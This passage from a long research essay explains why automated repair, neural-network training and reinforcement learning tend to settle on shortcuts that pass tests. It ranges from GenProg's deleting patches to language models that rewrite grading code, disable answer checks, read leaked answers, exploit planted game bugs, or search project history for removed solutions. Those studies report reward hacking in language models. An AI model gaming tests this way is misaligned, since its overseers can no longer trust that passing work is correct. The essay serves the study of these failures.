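- Run the discount line only if the ticket number isn't 7, which happens to be the number on the blank test form. Every other blank form still crashes the program.

Some repair systems build conditions from whatever values they observe during the failing test, so they generate many absurd-looking patches like the last one.

### Repairs that delete the problem

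GenProg, an early and widely studied repair system, edits programs at random and favours versions that pass more tests. Its developers reported that it fixed 55 of 105 faults in large open-source programs. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the patches and found correct ones for only 2 of the 105 faults.

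Faulty test scripts explain part of the gap. Some checked only that the program exited without reporting an error and ignored its output. For 37 of the 55 faults, none of GenProg's patches gave the right output even on the inputs in the test suite.

Another 110 of GenProg's patches gave the right output on those inputs. Of these, 104 had the same effect as a single deletion, such as removing a block of code or making a function return early. The same was true of 37 of 44 passing patches from RSRepair, which searches at random, and 22 of 27 from AE. A deletion can pass when the fault lies in code that the failing test runs but the other tests rarely run. Neither of the museum's tests covers a child's ticket, so a deletion that overcharges children can pass. Some of the real deletions were more harmful, removing critical checks or opening new security holes.

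Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that can only delete or disable code. Kali found passing patches for 27 faults, against 18 for GenProg, and correct patches for three, against GenProg's two.

They also reran GenProg with extra tests that exposed its wrong patches, and it produced no patches at all. One likely reason is that its search space, the set of patches it can generate, contained hardly any correct ones. The search space of a newer system, SPR, contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 faults, and only three of those patches were also in GenProg's. Changing the order in which a system considers patches can't help if none of them is correct. The extra tests still helped, because a developer who receives no patch at least knows that the fault is still there.

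### Counting the passing patches

Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, made a much larger count, using SPR and a related system, Prophet. They started from the same 105 faults but excluded 36 that were deliberate changes to the software, leaving 69 defects in eight programs. For each defect they built 16 search spaces, 1,104 in all, by varying how many statements the system could edit and how complicated the edits could be. They found a correct patch in at least one space for 24 of the defects. They ran both systems on all 16 spaces for each of these 24, a total of 768 runs of up to 12 hours each.

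For 15 of the 24 defects, no space contained more than one correct patch, and the most in any space was four. Wrong patches that passed the tests were typically hundreds to a thousand times as common as correct ones.

The interpreter for the programming language PHP was the exception, with passing patches outnumbering correct ones by only tens to one. PHP had 8,471 tests, while no other program had more than 773. For three PHP defects, the correct patches were the only ones the systems tried that passed the tests.

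### The same patches in a different order

SPR tries patches in an order its designers wrote by hand. It first tries changing an existing condition, then several ways of adding a condition, then replacing or inserting statements. Within each group, it tries patches to more suspicious statements first.

Prophet searches the same patches but ranks them with a statistical model learned from past repairs by human programmers. The model estimates the probability that a patch is correct, based on the patch itself and how it fits into the surrounding code.

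With the standard settings, the search space contained a correct patch for 19 defects. The table shows how often the first passing patch was correct.

| Program | Defects with a correct patch in the space | First pass correct, SPR | First pass correct, Prophet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHP | 13 | 9 | 10 |
| All others | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 11 | 15 |

The two systems had the same search space, tests and time limit, so the difference comes from the ranking. Most of the difference was in the programs with weaker tests. The numbers are small, and they measure whether a patch was correct, not how much harm a wrong one would do.

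Even so, a good order helped a lot. Of the 2,849 passing patches Prophet found in these runs, only 25 (fewer than 1%) were correct. But the first passing patch was correct for 15 of the 22 defects for which Prophet found at least one.

Long and Rinard also compared both rankings with a random order. They imagined a developer who reads up to ten passing patches for each defect and stops at the first correct one. Outside PHP, this developer would get correct patches for five defects with Prophet's order, four with SPR's, and between two and three on average with a random order. The figures were 11, 10, and about nine or ten for PHP, where a strong test suite made the order matter much less.

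### Why larger search spaces gave fewer repairs

Letting a repair system consider more patches can make it repair fewer defects. The largest search space contained correct patches for 24 defects instead of 19, but Prophet repaired far fewer defects when it searched that space.

| Prophet's result | Standard space | Standard space with more conditions | Largest space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects with a correct patch in the space | 19 | 19 | 24 |
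| First passing patch was correct | 15 | 11 | 6 |
| A wrong patch passed first | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| No patch passed within 12 hours | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The middle column shows the effect of wrong patches most clearly, because lack of time didn't affect its results. The only change was to allow conditions that use "less than" or "greater than", or that compare two variables. This quadrupled the number of passing patches to 11,415. At the museum, the system could now also make the discount line run only if the ticket number is above 7, or only if it is below 7. Both patches skip the line for the blank test form, so both pass. Each extra wrong patch can stop the search before it reaches the right one.

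Extra wrong patches do this damage only if the ranking puts them ahead of the correct patch. SPR's total stayed at 11 with the same additional conditions.

In the largest space, the systems could edit 2,000 statements instead of 200, and testing the extra candidates took too long. Prophet ran out of time on seven defects that had a correct patch in the space. SPR's total fell to seven. Long and Rinard concluded that repair systems need information beyond the test suite, such as the human repairs that Prophet learned from.

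### Language-model patches that pass but are wrong

Newer repair systems have a language model write the patches. Researchers often test them on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In each task, the system reads a bug report and edits the code, and the result is graded with tests the system can't see.

Several teams have rechecked patches that passed such tests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) ran each project's full test suite, because SWE-bench runs only the test files that the official fix changed. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) had a language model write stronger tests. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined SWE-Gym, a similar collection that developers use for training. The study counted a patch as wrong only if two language models judged it wrong and a script showed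 that it broke something that had worked before.

| Study | Passing patches checked | Wrong by that study's check |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 877, from three agents | 7.8% |
| Yu and colleagues | 11,041, from 30 agents | 19.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,854, from one model with 9 billion parameters | 26.1% |

The models, tasks and checks all differ, so the rising percentages aren't a trend. The top agent that Yu and colleagues examined scored 62.2% with the stronger tests, down from 78.8%.

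Many patches are hard to classify. Zhang and colleagues couldn't classify another 37.3%. Wang and colleagues found that 29.6% of passing patches behaved differently from the official fix in some situation. They inspected 77 of these and judged 22 wrong and four correct, but couldn't decide on the other 51. Stronger tests can also be too strict. Yu and colleagues found that their new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details specific to the official fix, and corrected them before calculating their results.

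Human reviewers apply a stricter standard than the tests do. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a human or an AI had written them. About half of the patches that passed the tests weren't good enough to adopt. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' strictness, because they accepted only 68% of the human patches that the projects had already adopted. They rejected some patches only for code quality, so the figure doesn't measure how many patches were wrong.

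One of the wrong patches closely resembles GenProg's deletions. SymPy, a mathematics library, has a check that rejects points with imaginary coordinates. Under one setting, the check also rejected ordinary points. The official fix corrected the check, but the agent's patch switched it off under that setting, so the library accepted imaginary coordinates too. The benchmark's tests for the task did not include any points with imaginary coordinates.

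Most wrong patches seem to be failed attempts at a real fix. Of the 100 that Yu and colleagues read, 47 had faulty logic and 35 handled the main case but missed others. The agents couldn't see the grading tests, so there is little reason to think they were trying to pass them without fixing the bug.

### Trying again after a failure

These rates show how often a passing patch is wrong, but not what happens when an agent keeps revising a patch until it passes. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) comes closer to showing that. In that study, models wrote patches for 449 tasks, with a set of AI-written tests to check them against and a separate set of hidden tests to grade them.

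In *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet's first patch passed the visible tests on 229 tasks, but 50 of those patches (22%) failed the hidden tests. On the remaining 220 tasks, the model used the test results to revise its patch. This produced 22 more patches that passed the visible tests, of which 14 (64%) failed the hidden tests.

A patch that passed only after revision was therefore about three times as likely to be wrong. This may be the effect that Stroebl and colleagues found with independent draws, since the tasks left over after the first attempt were probably harder. The model may also have revised its patches to pass the visible tests instead of fixing the bug. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. When the model was told only whether it had passed the visible tests, without being shown them, the rate of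 wrong passes was still high and slightly fewer patches passed the hidden tests.

Harder tasks don't always have a larger share of wrong passes. Zhang and colleagues grouped tasks by how many of a model's eight attempts passed. The share of wrong passes stayed between 19% and 36% in every group, whereas in the timetable example it rose steeply on tasks with few passes. This suggests that shortcuts became rarer at about the same rate as intended solutions. But the check detected only patches that broke existing behaviour, so it would have missed incomplete fixes, which may be more common on hard tasks.

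Tests can also reject correct patches. Zhang and colleagues judged 2,001 tasks and found that 55% had at least one test that did this. In one task, a test required a second feature that the bug report never mentioned. Of 40 attempts, 30 did what the report asked and failed, and the only one that passed went beyond the report. A satisficer with a test like this will reject the intended solution and keep searching, even if it considers that solution first.

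Benchmark designers have begun to correct such tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, were broken. AI agents under human supervision identified tests that let incomplete fixes through as the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks, and human engineers did so in 9.4%.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) is a repaired set of 642 tasks with stronger tests. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks, so almost none of its patches have the kinds of errors that the stronger tests detect. The best current models may therefore have lower error rates on tasks like these than the 2025 models and the 9-billion-parameter model.

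### From ranked lists to sampling

Wu and colleagues warn that the ratios Long and Rinard found apply only to the older systems. SPR and Prophet work through a ranked list of patches, whereas a language model draws patches with unequal probabilities, so the number of different wrong patches matters less than their total probability, the s in the formula s/(s + g). For example, a thousand wrong patches that the model almost never writes are less of a problem than one that it writes in a fifth of its draws.

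Training on human code may make sensible patches come up early for a language model, as human repairs did for Prophet. This would help explain why the rechecks found at most about a quarter of language-model patches to be wrong, while more than 99% of Prophet's passing patches were wrong.

The lesson about larger search spaces still applies to sampling, in a modified form. Raising the temperature, or giving an agent more tools, makes new plans likely enough to matter. The first passing patch is then correct more often only if the change raises g by a larger factor than it raises s.

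Developers can also sample many patches and rank them afterwards. Nafis (2026), in *Decided or Open?*, compared ways of doing this on 55,466 candidate patches for 488 Java bugs. A learned ranking put a correct patch first more often than the order in which the models generated them, by between 2.84 and 11.51 percentage points. That range covers every possible verdict on the patches nobody had checked. On two other benchmarks, the learned ranking did worse than choosing the patch the model had written most often. Among patches that passed the tests, too many were unchecked to show whether it beat PrevaRank, a rival ranking.

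Wu and colleagues point out that scoring a system on the best patch from a large pool is different from scoring it on the first passing patch within a fixed budget. A system that does well on the first measure may still do badly on the second if its good patches tend to come late. A developer can print Prophet's ranked list and see how far down the correct patch is, but with a language model has to estimate this from repeated samples.

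## What training makes a model try first

A language model's proposal distribution comes from its training. Developers usually train the model to predict text, fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and then reward it for answers that pass tests. Each stage makes the model more likely to propose some plans early.

Training is also a search for a network that does well on the training data, and it often stops at the first one that does well enough. Many networks can fit the same data but behave differently on new cases, so the finished model's behaviour depends partly on which of them training reaches first.

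### Why random networks compute simple functions

A network's parameters determine its *function*, meaning the output it gives for each input. Many different parameter settings produce the same function.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a network with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and an output of 0 or 1. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations of inputs, and so 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They set the parameters at random up to ten billion times and counted how often each function came up. A few functions came up again and again, whereas if all functions were equally likely, almost certainly none would have appeared twice. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(89r), so the most common made up about 1% of all draws. If this rule holds for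 the functions too rare to appear in the sample, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. All the common functions were simple, meaning that a compression program could greatly shorten their lists of 128 outputs.

Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, give a general reason. Take any fixed rule that turns inputs into outputs, choose an input at random, and let P(x) be the chance that the output is x. For many such rules,

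P(x) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(x) − b).

Here K̃(x) is an estimate of the Kolmogorov complexity of x, found by compressing x, and the constants a and b depend on the rule but not on x. For a neural network, the inputs to the rule are parameter settings and the outputs are functions. If a is 1 and b is 0, the right-hand side equals the weight in a simplicity prior.

The argument for the bound has three steps:

1. If the rule is simple, a short program can go through every input and work out how often each output occurs.
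2. An efficient code can then label each output with about 1 − log₂ P(x) bits, so common outputs get short labels.
3. The program and the label together identify x, so x has a description only slightly longer than its label.

An output with no short description can't be common, because any common output can be given a short label. One that comes up once in 1,024 draws, for example, needs a label of only 11 bits.

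Dingle and colleagues found this pattern in models of RNA folding, the body's daily clock, financial trading and plant growth. In the body-clock model, half of the inputs produced just 2% of the outputs. The bound doesn't apply if the rule that turns inputs into outputs is complicated. When they used a large table of random numbers as the rule, some outputs were much more common than others, but the common ones weren't especially simple.

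The bound is only an upper limit. It implies that complex outputs are rare, but simple outputs can be rare too, so an intended solution may not come up early even if it is simple.

### Does training keep this bias?

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested whether stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, favours the same functions as drawing parameters at random. For each task they trained between 10,000 and a million networks, stopped training each one when it first classified every training example correctly, and recorded its answers on new examples. They then estimated how often random parameters that fit the training data would give the same answers.

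The two sets of probabilities agreed closely for several kinds of network, several variants of SGD, and datasets including handwritten digits and film reviews. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the network's built-in bias mostly determines which function training finds, and that the training method has a smaller effect.

This is relevant to the argument between Quintin Pope and Daniel Kokotajlo about whether training resembles random sampling. If Mingard and colleagues are right, training is quite like drawing parameters at random and keeping a set that fits the training data. But random parameters produce simple functions far more often than complex ones, so the result is nothing like a random choice among the functions that fit.

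Earlier studies couldn't easily vary the strength of the bias toward simple functions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied it in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* by using a type of network whose bias weakens when its initial parameters are larger. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs in the seven-input problem and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that chose among them at random would do no better than chance on the other 64 inputs. The networks with the stronger bias made far fewer errors when the target function was simple, but both kinds did badly when it was very complex.

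A slightly weaker bias toward simple functions can let complex ones dominate, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. To prevent this, each extra bit must halve a function's probability. If each bit instead divided the probability by 2^0.9, or about 1.87, functions 100 bits more complex would, as a group, be about 1,000 times as likely as the simpler group.

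Networks with the stronger bias most often settled on a function simpler than the target. Such a function is similar to a shortcut, where the training data is the test.

Other researchers think the training method matters more. Some have tested this with Guess and Check, which draws random parameters until the network classifies every training example correctly. This is the same as sampling plans until one passes, but with networks. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024), wider networks did better on new examples when trained with SGD, but width made little difference with Guess and Check, so SGD must add a bias of its own. Extra depth harmed both kinds of network similarly, which suggests that this effect comes from the network's design. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that in one simplified model, networks that are wide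 relative to their depth need gradient descent to do well on new data.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, offer a way to reconcile the results. They noticed that random drawing had done badly in experiments with at most 32 training examples and well in those with many more. They used three small networks to estimate how random drawing would perform with 30, 300 and 600 training images, and SGD's advantage over it generally shrank as the number of images grew.

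These networks and datasets are tiny compared with those behind a language model. Mingard and colleagues themselves think that much of the recent progress in large models probably comes from biases added by the training method. So a developer can't assume that changing the training method wouldn't change a large model's preferences.

### Learning the easy clue and ignoring the rest

Suppose a network has to tell pictures of white swans from pictures of bears. Colour is an easy clue that works for nearly everything except polar bears. Shape is harder to compute but works almost every time. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly et al., 2020) uses this example to introduce experiments on which clues networks learn.

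A clue counted as simpler if the boundary it needed to separate the two classes had fewer straight pieces. In one dataset, the simplest clue needed one straight piece and each of the others needed four. Any one clue was enough to classify every example, but the trained networks used only the simplest. Scrambling all the others didn't change the networks' answers, while scrambling the simplest reduced them to guessing. This was true even with 249 of the harder clues and one simple one.

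In another dataset, each picture showed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck. Four standard image networks relied on the digit and ignored the vehicle. One of them classified 95.4% of the vehicles correctly when trained on the photographs alone.

Shah and colleagues made a dataset in which the easy clue was right 95% of the time and every hard clue was always right. The networks still relied on the easy clue and classified 94–95% of new examples correctly. When they removed the easy clue, the same kinds of network learned the hard ones and reached 100%. Combining several networks didn't solve the problem.

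Shah and colleagues built these datasets to expose the bias, and real data rarely separates so neatly into easy and hard clues. Morwani, Batra and colleagues later defined features more generally and established the bias for networks with one hidden layer (*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, 2023).

*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that if engineers have failed to solve a problem for decades, it probably has no trivial solution, so a very simple network that appears to solve it is most likely relying on a shortcut. This reasoning is much weaker for easy tasks, where a simple answer may well be right.

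None of these experiments measured plans. As jacob_cannell pointed out in the debate about Bensinger's argument, a simple network can produce long plans. But a similar effect may apply to plans, in which a learner that has found an easy way to score well gets little pressure from training to learn a better one.

### The arrival of the frequent

Evolution can also end up with whatever arises first. In *The Arrival of the Frequent*, Schaper and Louis (2014) simulated populations of RNA molecules, which are strings of four kinds of chemical letter that fold into shapes. In their model, mutations change a molecule's letters, but its success depends on its shape. Many more strings fold into some shapes than others, so those shapes are much easier to reach.

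The roughly 1.1 trillion RNA strings of 20 letters fold into only 11,219 shapes. Schaper and Louis found that the time a population takes to find a shape is roughly inversely proportional to the chance that a mutation produces it. Starting from one common shape, their simulated populations found the most frequent alternatives in about 1,000 generations. After two billion generations, they had still missed over 42% of the shapes that a single mutation could produce.

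In another simulation, 1,000 individuals started with the same shape, and two other shapes were fitter. A mutation produced the first of these with probability 0.067 and the second with probability 0.0015, so the first arose about 45 times as often. The first was much more likely to take over the population, even when the second was far fitter. No single mutation led from the first to the second, so once the first had taken over, the population couldn't easily evolve the second.

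In the simplest models of evolution, a new mutant's chance of spreading is roughly proportional to its advantage, so the second shape would need about 45 times the first's advantage to take over as often. Schaper and Louis call this effect "the arrival of the frequent", because the fittest form can't take over if it never appears.

The effect may also occur outside simulations. *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace* reports that drawing RNA sequences at random closely predicts how often different RNA shapes occur in nature, even though this method ignores natural selection.

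### Why reinforcement learning keeps what it finds first

Reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for passing tests, can produce the same effect. In a simple version, the model gives each plan i a score θᵢ and proposes it with probability

pᵢ = e^(θᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(θⱼ).

This formula is called the *softmax*. A *policy gradient* method then adjusts the scores in whatever direction raises the average reward fastest. If plan i earns a reward of rᵢ, and the average reward over all the model's proposals is J, its score changes at a rate proportional to

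pᵢ (rᵢ − J).

The probability pᵢ appears in this formula because the model gets a reward for a plan only when it proposes it.

Suppose a model proposes a shortcut with probability 0.01 and an intended solution with probability 0.001. Both pass the test and earn a reward of 1, and all other plans fail and earn 0. The average reward is 0.011, so the shortcut's score rises at a rate of 0.01 × (1 − 0.011) and the solution's at 0.001 × (1 − 0.011). The shortcut's score rises ten times as fast, even though both plans earn the same reward.

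The gap then widens, because the more often the model proposes the shortcut, the faster its score rises. If we treat all the failing plans as a single plan and follow the formula exactly, the probabilities develop like this:

| Stage of training | Shortcut | Intended solution | Failing plans | Share of passes that are shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 0.1% | 98.9% | 90.9% |
| Half of proposals pass | 49.4% | 0.6% | 50% | 98.8% |
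| 99% of proposals pass | 98.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 99.9% |

The probability of the intended solution rises to almost six times its starting value by halfway through training, then falls nearly back to that value as the shortcut displaces it. A developer who saw only the early rise might think the model was learning to solve the task properly.

A higher reward for the intended solution would help, but at the start it would have to be nearly ten times the shortcut's reward for the two scores to rise equally fast.

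Real training estimates these rates from a limited number of attempts, so the result depends partly on luck. The method can't reward a solution that the model hasn't tried. In a batch of 64 attempts, the model has a 47% chance of trying the shortcut at least once but only a 6% chance of trying the solution.

Some common training methods also reinforce early successes more strongly. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has the model attempt the same problem several times. It scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from that attempt's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. If only one attempt in eight passes, its score is seven times what each passing attempt would get if seven in eight passed. GRPO therefore strongly reinforces a shortcut that is the first thing to work, but only weakly reinforces an intended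 solution that turns up later, in a group where six shortcuts also pass.

A model can still abandon the strategies it finds first if the reward favours better ones. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes the DeepMind researcher David Silver on AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Over 40 days of training, it discovered the standard opening patterns that human players use in the corners of the board, then later dropped some of them for its own. In Go, a better pattern earns more reward because it wins more games. A test that gives a shortcut full marks offers no extra reward for finding something better.

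### Leaked answers that take longer to use

The policy-gradient formula also implies that a shortcut takes longer to become common if it is rarer at the start. If the shortcut is the only plan that earns a reward, this time is roughly proportional to 1/p, where p is its initial probability. Schaper and Louis found a similar rule for the discovery of RNA shapes.

In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems and leaked the correct answer in each prompt. In one version, the model could copy the answer directly. In three others, it first had to work out the answer from a calculation of one, two or three steps, such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12.

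With the direct leak, the model earned nearly the maximum reward within a few training steps. Each extra calculation needed to use the leak slowed the model's learning, but in every version it still learned to cheat and ended up close to the maximum reward.

Wang and colleagues argue that models cheat when a loophole is easier to find than a real solution. Their experiment supports the part about speed, but even a loophole that requires a three-step calculation is probably much easier to use than most of the problems are to solve. To test whether models choose honest solutions when those are easier, the experiment would have needed some loopholes that were harder to use than the problems were to solve.

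The leaks that were easiest to use were also the hardest to detect. When the model had to do a calculation to use a leak, it tended to write the calculation down, and a second model that read its reasoning could often spot the cheating. The second model did poorly when the first could just copy the answer. The shortcuts a model learns first may therefore leave the least evidence in its written reasoning.

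### Cheating that failed, then worked

A model may attempt a shortcut early but not make it work until later. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small language models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, on medium and hard programming problems. They gave the models permission to change the code that graded their answers, but never suggested doing so. Training went through three phases:

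| Training steps | What the models mostly did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to about 10 | Tried to rewrite the grading tests | Usually failed, because their own answers couldn't pass the rewritten tests |
| About 10 to 25 | Tried to solve the problems | Succeeded only occasionally |
| After about 25 | Rewrote the tests so that any answer would pass | Usually earned the reward |

Both models showed this pattern in all five runs with different random starting points. A developer who checked at step 20 would have seen the cheating fade and might have concluded that training had removed it.

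Wu and Tang suspected that the models went back to cheating because solving problems honestly earned too little reward. When they switched to easy and medium problems, the 4-billion-parameter model kept solving them honestly. The 3-billion-parameter model, which solved fewer of them, still went back to cheating.

That comparison changes the problems as well as the reward, so Wu and Tang also ran a test that kept the easier problems and limited how many correct answers could count towards each training update. As they lowered the limit from 50 to 10, the honest phase became shorter and successful cheating began earlier in both models. This is good evidence that cheating takes over sooner when honest solutions earn less reward, even if the problems stay the same.

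The experiment only partly supports the claim that shortcuts turn up before real solutions. Attempts to cheat came first, but most failed, and the models then worked honestly for a while before they found a way to cheat that worked. Wu and Tang also point out that developers don't normally let a model edit its own tests. Their results help explain why cheating takes over when it is possible, but not how often that happens in ordinary training.

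### What earlier training puts within reach

Some models don't take an available shortcut. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models a puzzle in which they had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The models could earn the reward by solving the puzzle or by altering the code that defined the puzzle or checked the answer. The researchers separately checked whether the answer solved the original puzzle, but didn't use this check in training.

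Of the eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. The other six got better at solving the puzzle, although cheating would have earned the same reward. They may have been so unlikely to cheat at first that honest solutions became dominant before cheating could. The policy-gradient example would have the same result if its two probabilities were swapped.

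Khalifa and colleagues then took models that hadn't learned to cheat and fine-tuned them on about 15,600 worked examples before the reinforcement learning. The examples came from o4-mini, an OpenAI model that occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a correct solution. The researchers kept every example that passed the test, as is common practice, and about 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, were cheats.

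The models still almost never cheated immediately after fine-tuning. During reinforcement learning, however, the cheating rates of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80–90%, and both models cheated more than 96% of the time in a final evaluation. Two smaller models stayed below 20%, and Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated at all. Testing the models just before reinforcement learning would therefore not have shown which ones would go on to cheat almost constantly.

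Khalifa and colleagues tested whether the share of cheats mattered by fine-tuning three smaller models on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. All three models began cheating later with the 5% share than with the higher shares. Llama 3.2 3B eventually cheated about 80% of the time at every share. Qwen2.5-3B's cheating rate levelled off at about 19% with the 5% share and at roughly 45–52% with the higher shares.

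Fine-tuning also seems to have influenced which shortcut a model used. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B nearly always cheated by disabling the check on its answer. Qwen2.5-3B, one of the two models that had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, always changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach. The two models also differ in size, which may explain some of the difference. But Khalifa and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning examples taught the larger model a particular way to cheat, as well as a tendency to cheat.

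The filter let those examples through because it used the same test that the cheats had already passed. To remove them, a developer would need a second check that the cheats can't pass, such as comparing each answer with the original puzzle.

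## Do language-model agents take more shortcuts on hard tasks?

People often expect an AI agent to cheat when a task is too hard for it. This expectation combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that agents take more shortcuts as tasks get harder, and the second is that shortcuts come up early in a run, before real solutions.

The frequency claim can be true simply because real solutions become rarer on hard tasks, as the formula s/(s + g) implies. Evidence that agents also try shortcuts more often on hard tasks would be a stronger finding.

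### First proposal or fallback

A shortcut is a *first proposal* if the agent is as likely to try it at the start of a run as later on. It is a *fallback* if the agent turns to it only after honest attempts have failed. For example, one lodger might pull the battery out of the smoke alarm straight away, while another does so only after looking for a new battery in the drawer and asking the neighbours. The alarm ends up silent in both cases, so the outcome alone doesn't show which kind of shortcut was taken.

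Suppose two agents face a task so hard that all their honest attempts fail:

| | Steady agent | Fallback agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a shortcut on each of attempts 1 to 5 | 10% | 1% |
| Chance of a shortcut on each of attempts 6 to 10 | 10% | 18% |
| Has taken a shortcut by attempt 5 | 41% | 5% |
| Has taken a shortcut by attempt 10 | 65% | 65% |

About the same number of the fallback agent's and the steady agent's ten-attempt runs end in a shortcut, so that count alone can't distinguish them. A limit of five attempts would prevent nearly all of the fallback agent's shortcuts but fewer than half of the steady agent's.

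Both agents also take more shortcuts on hard tasks. If an honest attempt would succeed on the third try, the steady agent has a 19% chance of taking a shortcut before then, and the fallback agent has a 2% chance. So a rise in shortcuts with difficulty doesn't show which kind of agent we have. A late first shortcut doesn't show this either, because a steady agent that kept going would take its first shortcut on the tenth attempt on average.

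### Games with adjustable difficulty

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of the frequency claim, using text games with planted loopholes. Each game gave the model access to files. One contained the answer, and another contained the game's source code, with a bug the model could exploit. The software recorded a hack whenever a model read the answer or used the bug, so nobody had to judge afterwards whether it had cheated.

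Roth and colleagues made three games harder in five steps:

| Game | What they changed | Easiest | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wordle (guess a five-letter word) | Guesses allowed | 6 | 2 |
| Tower of Hanoi (move a stack of disks) | Number of disks | 3 | 7 |
| 15-Puzzle (slide tiles into order) | Random moves used to shuffle the tiles | 5 | 50 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.6 Plus each played every game ten times at each level, for 750 runs in total. For most models and games, the hack rate rose from each level to the next. With ten runs per combination, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so the overall rise is better evidence than any single increase. The rate includes hacks that didn't lead to a win, so its rise shows that the models tried shortcuts more often, not just that they won honestly less often.

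Difficulty also changed how many moves a shortcut saved. The Tower of Hanoi forbids putting a larger disk on a smaller one, but the bug allows it. With three disks, the shortest honest solution takes 7 moves and the shortest rule-breaking one takes 5. With seven disks, they take 127 and 13 moves. An agent biased toward short plans would therefore have much more reason to cheat in the harder game, even if it had never failed at anything.

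A hard task doesn't lead to many shortcuts if the shortcuts are hard too. In another experiment, Roth and colleagues made the Wordle answer available in six ways, from telling the model where it was to encrypting it among many other files. The hack rate fell as the answer became harder to find. Qwen and Kimi read the answer in every run when the prompt gave its location, but never did otherwise.

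Pressure in the prompt made little difference. Some prompts told the models that another model would replace them if they lost, but Claude and Gemini hacked less under the high-pressure prompts than under the mild ones. Prompts that forbade hacking reduced it in all five models without eliminating it.

Shortcuts can also spread more easily between agents when honest solutions are rare. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, set up chains of coding agents, each starting with a model that had learned to trick a faulty test. Each later agent saw several programs by the agent before it, all of which had passed the test. Across all tasks, honest programs generally diluted the hacks as the chain went on. But on tasks that a model solved honestly no more than half the time, the hacks persisted in several chains and became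 more common in some. When few honest programs pass, hacks make up more of the examples that the next agent sees.

### Searching for the answer in real software

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave eight models three attempts at each of 20 tasks from three large software projects, including the Linux kernel. The projects' programmers had already made the changes that the tasks asked for, but Gui removed those changes from the project history and blocked internet access, so models that looked for the answers couldn't find them.

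Nearly every model searched the project history for later versions, tried to recover deleted data, or searched the rest of the computer. More models tended to make such attempts on harder tasks. The only two tasks where no model did were correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a label for a file format.

This supports the frequency claim, but the measure of difficulty is awkward. Gui used the spread of a model's rewards over repeated attempts, which is zero both for tasks the model always fails and for tasks it always solves. A large spread therefore identifies tasks at the edge of the model's ability, not the hardest ones. Gui also chose all 20 tasks to be challenging, and reports which kinds of search appeared in any of the three runs instead of how often they appeared.

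A hard task is not enough to make an agent look for a shortcut, since the models differed greatly on the same tasks. In the second half of the task list, MiniMax M3.1 Flash searched for the answer on nine tasks out of ten. Kimi K2.7 did nothing suspicious except on one task about a build system, where it looked through installed software, which Gui thought was probably ordinary engineering. Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui ran as a comparison, made no clear attempt at a shortcut on any of the 20 tasks.

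### Hard problems that produce honest failures

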